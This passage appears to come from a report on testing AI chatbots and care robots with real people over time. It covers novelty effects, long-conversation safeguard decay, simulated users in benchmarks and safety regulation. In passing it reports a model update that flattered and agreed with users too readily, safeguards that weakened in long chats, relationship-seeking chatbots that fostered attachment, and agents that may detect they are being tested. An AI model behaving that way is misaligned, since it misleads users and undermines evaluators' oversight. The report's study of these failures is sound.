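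| Next 10 minutes | 5 | 0 | 5 | █████ |
| Week 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | ███ |
| Week 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | ████ |
| Week 12 | 1 | 7 | 8 | ████████ |
| Week 26 | 1 | 10 | 11 | ███████████ |

A team running a 20-minute study would find that errors fell from 8 to 5 and might conclude that people become safer with practice. A four-week trial that compared only its start and end would support the same conclusion, since errors would have halved. After 12 weeks, the same comparison would show no change. The team would need several measurements to see that errors fell and then rose, and that by week 26 they were more common than at the start.

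### 120 long-term robot studies

Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term interactions with social robots*, reviewed 120 long-term studies from 2003 to 2023. They define "long-term" as more than three sessions with the same users over three days, although some of the included studies had exactly three sessions. This definition is generous, but it fits a field in which most studies have had only one session.

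The studies lasted 48 days on average, ranging from 3 to 570. Among studies that reported their length, the share lasting less than a month rose from 22% in 2003 to 2012 to 54% in 2013 to 2023. Matheus and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers who would once have run a single session now run several, which would be an improvement. Where total contact time could be estimated, it averaged about nine hours per person, which is less than the time the assistant robot would be in use on an ordinary day in a care home.

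In other respects, these studies are much closer to ordinary use than most laboratory work. About 86% took place in real settings such as homes and schools, and the robot was fully autonomous in 76%. But they averaged only 25 participants. Only 45 studies measured engagement over time, and only six explicitly tried to measure or describe the role of novelty. Common questionnaires, including Godspeed, were not designed for repeated use, so a change in scores may partly reflect people's growing familiarity with the questions.

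Nobody knows how long a study has to be to outlast the novelty effect. One team in the review proposed at least three weeks. Another saw attachment to a small home robot decline after two weeks of a 30-week study, while a third found no sign of a novelty effect after five weekly sessions with a mindfulness robot. There may have been no effect in that study, or five weeks may have been too short for the effect to fade.

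Whether a study finds that engagement declines can also depend on how researchers divide up the data. *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions* (2020) reports that engagement fell significantly for every autistic child who had a robot at home for a month. One child was engaged 82% of the time in the first tenth of the month and 19% in the last. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot* (2019) also describes autistic children who had a robot at home for a month, but finds no significant trend across sessions. The two papers give the same figures for engagement after the robot spoke, so they probably draw on the same deployment. If so, a reader could cite that deployment as evidence for or against a loss of interest.

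Other researchers have seen interest decline. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) cites one study in which children responded less socially to robot tutors over time, and another in which they grew bored with robots at school. But engagement is a poor measure of safety, whether it rises or falls. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) warns that treating it as a sign of therapeutic value can hide unintended consequences. For example, a child who uses a robot more every week could be benefiting from it or withdrawing from other people.

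### Homes, wine and bread

Opinions of a robot don't always decline steadily. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), de Graaf and colleagues placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months and collected data six times. Users' evaluations fell at first and later rose. De Graaf and colleagues connect the rise with the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something more as it becomes familiar. A study that stopped during the fall would have reported that people were going off the robot. (Dropout can also produce a rise like this, so researchers should check whether the same individuals changed their minds.)

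Abendschein, Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, suggest why habituation might be uneven. They interviewed nine students who had lived with a robot kitten for six weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The students' accounts suggested several kinds of novelty, including what they had imagined beforehand, the technology itself and their relationship with the kitten. One kind could fade while another remained. Nine retrospective interviews can't establish a general pattern, but the idea is plausible. A resident may get used to the assistant robot's wheels long before she gets used to it contradicting her.

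People's stated opinions of a new robot can also conflict with how they use it. *Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect* (2024) describes a wine-recommendation robot that Reimann and colleagues put in a small supermarket. The people who used it had no intention of buying wine, and their behavior suggested a very different evaluation from the surveys. Groups also used it more than individuals did. Reimann and colleagues suspect a novelty effect, and they propose indicators and thresholds for detecting one. Other teams can test these thresholds, which probably makes them more useful than the usual sentence about novelty in a paper's list of limitations. For the assistant robot, a similar warning sign would be visitors asking it to fetch things they don't need.

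A deployment in a Japanese bakery had nearly the opposite result. The robot became more influential as people got used to it. In an earlier one-week study in the same shop, *Service Robots in a Bakery Shop*, Song and Baba (2022) had found that a robot inside the store had a positive effect through its recommendations. For *New Comer in the Bakery Store*, Song, Baba and colleagues (2024) kept a small humanoid there two days a week for six months and asked 378 departing customers whether they had bought bread that the robot recommended.

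| Customers | First meeting | Two or three meetings | Four or more meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly visitors | 8% | 33% | 48% |
| Monthly visitors or less often | 27% | 25% | 27% |

Researchers who ran only a short study would have concluded that regular customers mostly ignored the robot. Song and colleagues suggest that regulars arrive with fixed shopping habits, which weakened as they got to know the robot. But the researchers surveyed each person only once, so each column describes different people. Regulars who disliked the robot may have avoided the shop on the two days it was there, which would leave those who liked it in the last column.

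If the robot really did become more persuasive, the effect that helped it sell bread would be worrying in a robot that sometimes gives bad medical advice, because a resident might question the advice in the first week but follow it in the tenth.

The staff also became more familiar with the robot. At first they addressed it formally and kept their distance, but later they chatted with it and touched its head and hands. Because it greeted customers aloud, they no longer had to watch the door so closely. This helped in a busy shop, but care home staff who relied on a robot in this way would be less likely to notice when it failed to announce someone. Only three employees gave interviews, so their accounts are better evidence that such reliance can develop than of how often it does.

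The robot also changed over the six months. A hidden operator spoke through it, and the staff taught her about ingredients and gave her new jobs, such as explaining the evening discounts. Some of the robot's growing influence may therefore have come from a better-informed operator.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Longer studies are cheaper to run with chatbots, because participants already own the hardware. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people each.

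Voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and emotional dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, although they tended to reduce dependence. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

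Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but not how long people used the chatbot. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one increased loneliness overall. It does provide good evidence that how two designs compare can change with the amount of use.

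A larger set of trials, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), comes closer to separating novelty from attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes how they altered a model's internal activations to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. More than 3,500 people took part. Over four weeks, participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less, but showed more signs of attachment and more desire for future AI companionship. A month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health. These results suggest that a company could be wrong to treat falling satisfaction as a sign that users are losing interest and that dependence is no longer a concern.

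### Long conversations

A chatbot's behavior can also change within one conversation. A language model receives the earlier messages as part of its input for each new reply, so its input at the two-hundredth message is very different from its input at the start. If its safety training consisted mostly of short exchanges, that training may not reliably predict how it will behave in a long one.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that went against its safeguards. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an updated model was more than 95%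 reliable in long, challenging conversations. This is encouraging, but OpenAI measured it on cases it chose for their difficulty, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary long conversations.

Long conversations are riskier even if the safeguards don't weaken, because they contain more replies. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. A conversation with 10 replies has about a 1% chance of containing a dangerous one, and a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance. If the rate rises to 0.5% after the first 50 replies, the chance for the 200-reply conversation is about 55%. A team should therefore report the failure rate per reply at different points in the conversation, as well as the rate per conversation. A test that used only ten-reply conversations would give the same result whether or not the safeguards weakened after the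 tenth reply.

### When the manufacturer changes the system

Manufacturers can replace the language model, rewrite its prompt (the standing instructions it receives), give it new tools or let it remember earlier conversations. With memory, the system behaves differently for each user even without a new release. The robot that residents use in December may therefore behave very differently from the one studied in January, even if its name and hardware are the same.

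In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which users would have seen under the same name. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, which is about as good as guessing.

An update can also pass its tests and still make a system worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the new version within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the results of standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also said it had relied too much on short-term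 feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People may well enjoy flattery in a first session but be worse off after months of it.

Updates can be especially risky for experienced users. Suppose the old robot always paused before it turned, and staff learned to step past it during the pause. A new version that turns without pausing might be safe with new participants, who have no such habit, but hit a nurse who still expects the pause. The team should test updates with people who know the old version.

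Changes in people and changes in software are also hard to tell apart. If every care home receives the robot in January and the manufacturer updates it in March, a rise in errors in April could come from the update or from three months of growing complacency. Introducing the robot to different homes in different months helps, because some users will then be new when the update arrives. If errors jump at the same time in every home, the update is the more likely cause.

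### Which changes should void earlier evidence

A behavioral safety claim applies to one version of a system, so strictly speaking it no longer applies after any update. Enforcing this would be impractical for a company that updates its software every week, and it could delay urgent safety fixes. A more workable rule is to discard the evidence that a change could plausibly affect and keep the rest.

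| Change to the assistant robot | Evidence to discard until someone repeats the tests | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained language model | Advice, refusals, and how people talk to and trust the robot | Force limits built into the motors |
| New prompt or safety filter | Advice and refusals | Contact force and stopping distance |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Advice tested in single conversations, and findings about attachment | Contact force and stopping distance |
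| New tool, such as ordering medicines | Any overall claim of safety | Force limits built into the motors |
| Faster arm | Contact force, stopping distance and where people stand | Accuracy of medical advice |
| Corrected spelling on the screen | None | All of it |

Developers can't always predict what a change will affect, so they should also run a fixed set of tests on every version. Suppose the team has 2,000 questions from residents, and the old model gives dangerous answers to 20 of them. The new model corrects 8 of those but fails on 24 questions that the old one answered safely, for a total of 36 failures. If the two versions were equally safe, each of the 32 results that changed would be as likely to improve as to worsen. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would be about 0.7%, so the team should hold back the update.

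Using the same questions makes this comparison more sensitive, because a difference in difficulty between two sets of questions can't affect it. The questions need to include safe requests as well as dangerous ones, so that the test also catches needless refusals. The team should also include some long conversations and ask each question several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

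A fixed test set can't detect a harm that none of its questions cover. If the new version can order medicines, the old questions won't reveal that it orders twice the right dose. The team has to write new tests for each new ability and add cases found by monitoring the system after release. The test set also can't show whether nurses have stopped checking the robot's deliveries. To find that out, the team has to go back to the care home and watch the nurses.

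## Benchmarks and simulated users in place of people

Watching nurses takes months, and a company that updates its software every week can't do it for every version. Developers therefore run most tests of AI agents without people.

The simplest of these tests is a benchmark of fixed questions with an answer key. MedQA, for example, contains multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Each question already includes the relevant symptoms, and the test ends when the model answers. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that even benchmarks about effects on people often score isolated replies. Those that do can't detect an agent that encourages dependence a little in every conversation.

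To test whole conversations, developers use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person. In τ-bench, a popular benchmark for customer service agents, the simulated user receives instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and writes messages to the agent. The agent can read and edit a database. Afterwards, a program grades the agent, so nobody has to read the conversation. The program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and, in some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain certain information.

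These automatic scores can pass failed tasks and fail successful ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people played the customer in τ-bench. They considered 70.6% of the tasks scored as failures successful, and 33% of those scored as successes unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can be wrong too, since they may be happy with a refund that company policy forbids, but a high score doesn't mean that most customers got what they wanted.

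### 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios

A large experiment in medicine shows how much test scores can differ from results with people. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

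The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

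When the models were given the full scenarios and answered alone, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Among people using the same models, less than 34.5% named a relevant condition and less than 44.2% chose the right course of action. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people using a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

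| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario and answers | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss happened because people left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. More symptoms came up later in just 7 of those. In two other conversations, people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can mean bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to that person and lying down in a dark room to the other.

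At least another 31 percentage points disappeared after the model mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people then named, 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. When a model lists stress, migraine and meningitis, the right answer is on the list, but the patient still has to make the hardest decision, which is choosing among them.

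The figures for identifying conditions probably exaggerate the danger. Someone who rightly goes to hospital doesn't need to know the name of the disease, and a participant paid £2.25 has little reason to list every possibility. Choosing the right course of action matters more for safety, and accuracy on that dropped by a smaller amount, from 56.3% to at most 44.2%. The participants also weren't ill. A real patient knows what the headache feels like, but may be too frightened or confused to describe it well.

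### What the tests without people predicted

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly scored above the human pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions, but people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The team then repeated the experiment in 300 conversations with GPT-4o simulating the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both higher than the rates for people.

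The simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. When they chose the right action 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, people did only 2 to 3.3 points better on average, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and human performance. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten scenarios per model, but even the most favorable end of the uncertainty ranges is about 6 points.

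The simulated patients were also too similar to each other. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Simulating more patients would not have fixed this, because each new one would have behaved almost exactly like the others.

### Do newer models do better?

All three models are now old, since the experiment took place between August and October 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. More knowledge can add only about 5 points when a model already names a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Better questions and clearer advice from the model could help people much more.

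There is good evidence that asking questions helps. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of an agent that ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the users described their own symptoms to it. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information and were 27.57% more accurate on average. For 517 participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the agent's list of five possible diagnoses was also more accurate than lists from clinicians who read the same conversation but couldn't ask their own questions.

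This suggests that a better interview can recover much of the information people leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the agent's diagnoses, not users' conclusions, so the study doesn't show whether people have become better at acting on a correct suggestion.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which helps people decide how urgently to see a clinician. OpenAI developed it alongside its own benchmark, HealthBench. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* warns that ChatGPT Health's errors may reach patients with no clinician in between. A benchmark can measure how good the advice is, but only a study with people can measure how many of them follow it.

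### Changing the simulated customer

An agent's benchmark score can depend on which language model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent, GPT-4o, on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost 9 percentage points. Each figure comes from only three runs, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, a company could make its agent look better by choosing a model that plays a more helpful customer.

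The team also compared simulated customers with people. They first measured how often the agent succeeded at each task in five runs with a simulated customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%, and asked people to play the customer.

With participants in the US, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated success rate for the same 18 tasks was 50% by design, so the simulation overestimated success by only about 5 points on average. The 67% to 76% above is not comparable because it comes from a different mix of tasks.

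This average conceals much larger errors, which Seshadri and colleagues measured with a calibration error:

calibration error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|

h₁ to h₆ are the agent's success rates with people at the six difficulty levels, s₁ to s₆ are its success rates with simulated customers, and the weights w₁ to w₆ are each level's share of the human attempts. For US participants, the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. Where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of people. These errors are in opposite directions, so they partly cancel in the average, but the calibration error includes both.

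Even a perfect simulation would not score zero, because chance differences also count as errors. When Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of people on the same tasks, a similar measure came to 8.1 points, versus 9.6 for customers simulated by GPT-4o and 17.2 for those simulated by GPT-5.1.

The way *Lost in Simulation* sorted its tasks probably also adds to the error. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, there is a 33% chance that it fails all five runs and the task is put in the 0% group. People would then seem to do surprisingly well on that task, even if they behaved exactly like the simulated customers. The 15.1 is therefore good evidence that simulated customers differ from people, but it probably overstates the difference.

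### Two dialects and one simulated score

The agent did much worse with people who speak African American Vernacular English than with people who speak Standard American English.

| US participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
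| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, so its figures are less certain. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

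A single simulated score can't be right for both dialects, and here it was least accurate for the people the agent served worst. If the team building the assistant robot tested it only with simulated residents who write standard English, they couldn't detect this gap from the score.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of those with people. The person alone was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people, for reasons such as misunderstanding the instructions or following only part of them. Some of these errors come from role-playing, because a real customer has no instruction sheet to misread, so the agent's success rate with real customers might be higher than 45.2%. But people also forget details and misunderstand questions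 in ordinary life, and fixing only the simulated failures would do little to help them.

### Customers who are too easy, or know too much

The same problem appears with a newer agent. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, so it failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the easiest simulated user.

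The simulated customers were easy to serve partly because they were polite and gave all the details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. In a small trial, the researchers told one model how real customers differ from simulated ones, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

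Simulated users run on the newest models can differ from real users in when they push back, which matters more for safety. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had disagreed or agreed with the user's belief, and compared the user's actual next message with one written by a simulated user. Real users disputed the chatbot's reply 20.5% of the time when it disagreed with them and 8.2% of the time when it agreed. Luna, a GPT-6 model, disputed the reply 27.1% of the time in both cases.

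Luna seemed to respond mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot agreed with a belief that was probably wrong, Luna often corrected it, even though Luna was supposed to hold that belief. It objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users.

If a resident wrongly believes that she hasn't taken her blood-pressure pill and the robot agrees, she will probably take a second one. A simulated resident like Luna would often correct the robot before any harm was done, so the simulation would hide the kind of mistake the team needs to find. The evidence is preliminary, because Huang did not plan this analysis in advance and another language model judged which beliefs were wrong. Not every model behaved this way. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were more sensitive to disagreement, as people are, but they objected about twice as often as real users when the chatbot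 disagreed with them.

### Repeating a study of reliance without the people

Many safety claims depend on whether people rely on an AI system's answer. In the Rel-A.I. study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer, with wording such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. Wang and Hu repeated this in October 2026 with language models in place of the people (*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, 2026). They compared 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subject areas and three levels of certainty.

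Mistral Small was the most accurate of four models in a version of the test that balanced the order of the answer options, but its reliance rates still differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. For confident answers about college mathematics, people relied on the system 90.1% of the time, while Mistral Small did so 43.2% of the time. In a different version of the test, Phi 3.5 relied on unsure answers about mathematics 83.3% of the time, compared with 14.6% for people.

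Mistral Small got the broad order right, relying more on confident answers than on unsure ones. It was much worse at predicting how reliance varied between subjects. Its average error was 8.3 points, whereas assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that a new study with 50 people would have an error of about 3.5 points, so a small human study would have been far more informative than any of the four models.

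The study tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and today's best models might do better. The human figures come from just 50 people. Still, a safety team using Phi 3.5 in place of people would have concluded that people ignore warnings of uncertainty, and one using Mistral Small would have badly underestimated how much people trust a confident answer.

### When a valid reply is enough

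Simulated users can work well in a narrower role. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In some tasks, information is missing or contradictory, and the agent has to notice this and ask the user. A language model plays the user and answers only from a set of facts prepared for that task.

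In the developers' check of 20 situations from each of 20 tasks, human reviewers judged between 95.83% and 100% of the simulated user's replies reasonable, depending on which model played the user. The benchmark tests whether an agent knows when to ask and can use the answer, which would not work if the simulated user made facts up. The reviewers' judgments are good evidence that the simulated user is suitable for this purpose.

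A simulated user's reply can be reasonable without being typical of real people. If an assistant robot asks which pills a resident has taken today, "the white one, at eight" is a valid answer, but real residents might say "I think so", name the wrong pill or tell the robot to ask their daughter. A reviewer who checks replies one at a time can confirm that each makes sense, but not that the simulated user gives each kind of reply as often as real residents do.

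The rate of harm depends on how often people answer completely. Suppose a care-home robot gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of cases after a complete answer and in 5% after an incomplete one. If simulated residents always answer completely, the measured rate is 0.1%. If 30% of real residents answer incompletely, the rate in the care home is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.57%, almost 16 times as high, even though every simulated reply was valid.

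### Finding failures and estimating rates

Simulated users can reveal a fault even if they aren't typical. Suppose the team runs 10,000 simulated conversations overnight, and the robot recommends a double dose in six of them. An engineer can read all six, and if a resident could plausibly have said what the simulated user said, the fault is real and the team should fix it, however often such conversations occur. The team can also simulate an overdose or a suicidal resident without putting anyone at risk, and repeat the whole test after every update.

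Simulation can also help developers choose between designs. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four language models, and GPT-4o then simulated each person in the same experiment. The simulated participants produced roughly the same overall ranking of the models but poorly predicted individual preferences. Zhou and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers compare many agents in simulation, then check the ranking with people on a smaller set of tasks.

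That check matters most when developers have also used simulated users to train the agent. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an assistant trained with a role-playing language model earned higher scores from that model. But real people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, so the training had no detectable benefit for them.

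These results do not measure the rate of harm among real users. The six double doses in 10,000 simulated conversations could correspond to one or to sixty in the same number of conversations in a care home. Even 30,000 simulated conversations without a failure would not provide the same evidence as 30,000 conversations with residents. The agent may also detect from a simulated user that it is being tested.

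Caban argues that errors in the tasks, the simulated users and the scoring multiply. If the three stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid information, 42% is left. This is a rule of thumb, and errors sometimes cancel, as they partly did in the average for US participants. But a team can't know whether the errors have canceled unless it also tests with people.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) calls for simulations that researchers have validated against people, so that developers can improve their agents quickly before paying for human studies. Such validation is realistic for common outcomes. For example, a few hundred people would be enough to show that an agent completes bookings 64% of the time with people and 78% in simulation, and the team could then allow for the difference. Validation is much harder for rare harms. If six double doses occurred in simulation, a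 validation study with 500 residents would probably contain none to compare them with.

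## What rules and developers now require

A study with 500 residents would cost the assistant robot's manufacturer far more than another night of simulated conversations, so the manufacturer may run one only if required to. Regulators and standards bodies require quite thorough tests of machines, but outside medicine they rarely require tests of what people do around those machines.

### Robots in factories

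Factory robots have some of the most detailed safety standards. In February 2025, ISO, the international standards body, published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its main standard for these robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers its use in a particular workplace, from installation to decommissioning (ISO, 2025), and now includes most of the older specification on contact with people.

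ISO (2025) no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in part 1, because only an application can be validated as collaborative. An arm that can safely hand someone a sponge may not be safe when it holds a knife. This sensible change would rule out calling a robot "proven safe with people" without saying what it is doing and where.

Two mandatory annexes in part 1 set out how to measure a robot's stopping time and distance and, for one class of robot, the greatest force it can exert. Neither measurement requires a person. The standard does not set a minimum period for testing with workers. It is voluntary, and ISO does not inspect robots. A manufacturer can pay a test laboratory to certify its robot or declare that the robot complies.

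ISO 10218 assumes a workplace closed to the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult. Part 1 of the standard excludes healthcare robots, service robots and consumer products, among other uses. If the assistant robot's manufacturer bought an arm that meets the standard, this would be evidence about the arm's force and stopping distance, not about the finished robot's safety in a care home.

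### Robots in homes and care homes

The closest standard for the assistant robot is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. Manufacturers assess the risks and check their precautions with methods such as measurements, practical tests and observation of the robot in operation. Some of these tests could involve residents, but the standard sets no minimum number of residents or trial length. As with factory robots, outside certification is optional.

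A new edition will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, but not medical robots. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026.

ISO has been drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively, which includes most humanoids. These robots need separate rules partly because cutting the power, the usual way to make a machine safe, can make a two-legged robot fall on someone. Even a finished version would not settle whether a humanoid is safe in a care home, because the standard is for industrial robots.

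The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, is binding on anyone who sells machinery in the EU. Manufacturers have to assess a machine's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and document how they reduced them. They also have to consider the psychological stress that interacting with the machine may cause. A force sensor cannot measure this stress, but the regulation does not require a trial with users to measure it.

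Manufacturers can assess most types of machine themselves, but they must involve an outside body for some, including machines whose safety functions depend on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". The assistant robot would need an outside assessment if it used such a system to detect people in its path, but probably not if it relied on weak motors and a simple bumper.

When the EU formally cites a standard, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Serbian standards institute's page *naSRPS EN ISO 13482* lists both the old directive and the new regulation as related to the draft standard for service robots, but does not mark the draft as formally cited.

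### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring evidence for a behavioral safety claim. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to set metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing the systems against them, consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups, and monitor the systems after release. In 2026, the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage of patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

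Providers of systems for the listed uses can meet their testing duties without a trial in real-world conditions, and for most of these uses they assess their own compliance. They may choose to run such a trial with people before release for up to six months, with a possible extension of another six. This requires approval from a public authority and, in most cases, informed consent from participants. Six months would be long enough to see a nurse begin to check the robot's deliveries less often.

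An ordinary companion chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses. Its provider mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, and must not use manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. A provider can satisfy the first duty with a line of text on the screen, without producing any evidence of how months of conversation affect users.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

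Medical device rules are the most likely to require evidence from people, but whether they apply depends largely on what the manufacturer says its product is for. The assistant robot's software is probably a medical device if the company sells it as a way to decide whether a resident should take a pill, but it may not be if the company sells it as a friendly companion. OpenAI, for example, states that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

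In the EU, an outside body has to assess most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and manufacturers have to provide a clinical evaluation. They can sometimes base this on published research or data from an equivalent device instead of a new trial. When a device needs authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the manufacturer can often show without a clinical trial that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Neither the EU nor the US sets a standard length for trials.

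The FDA also expects usability tests for many devices. Its 2016 guidance recommends a final test with at least 15 people from each group of users, such as patients and nurses. Such a test is good for finding a confusing button, but if none of the 15 people makes a serious error, the result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 18%, by the zero-event calculation.

When FDA advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorized any such device. Earlier that year, Woebot's maker had closed its chatbot app, and its founder partly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA requirements. Many people talk about their mental health with general-purpose chatbots that have not gone through FDA review. The rules can therefore require the most evidence from companies that make medical claims, even if people use other products in the same way.

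### State laws on companion chatbots

Some US states regulate companion chatbots, including those not described as medical. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and to remind certain users during long conversations that they are talking to an AI. Neither requires a trial with users or an independent audit before release.

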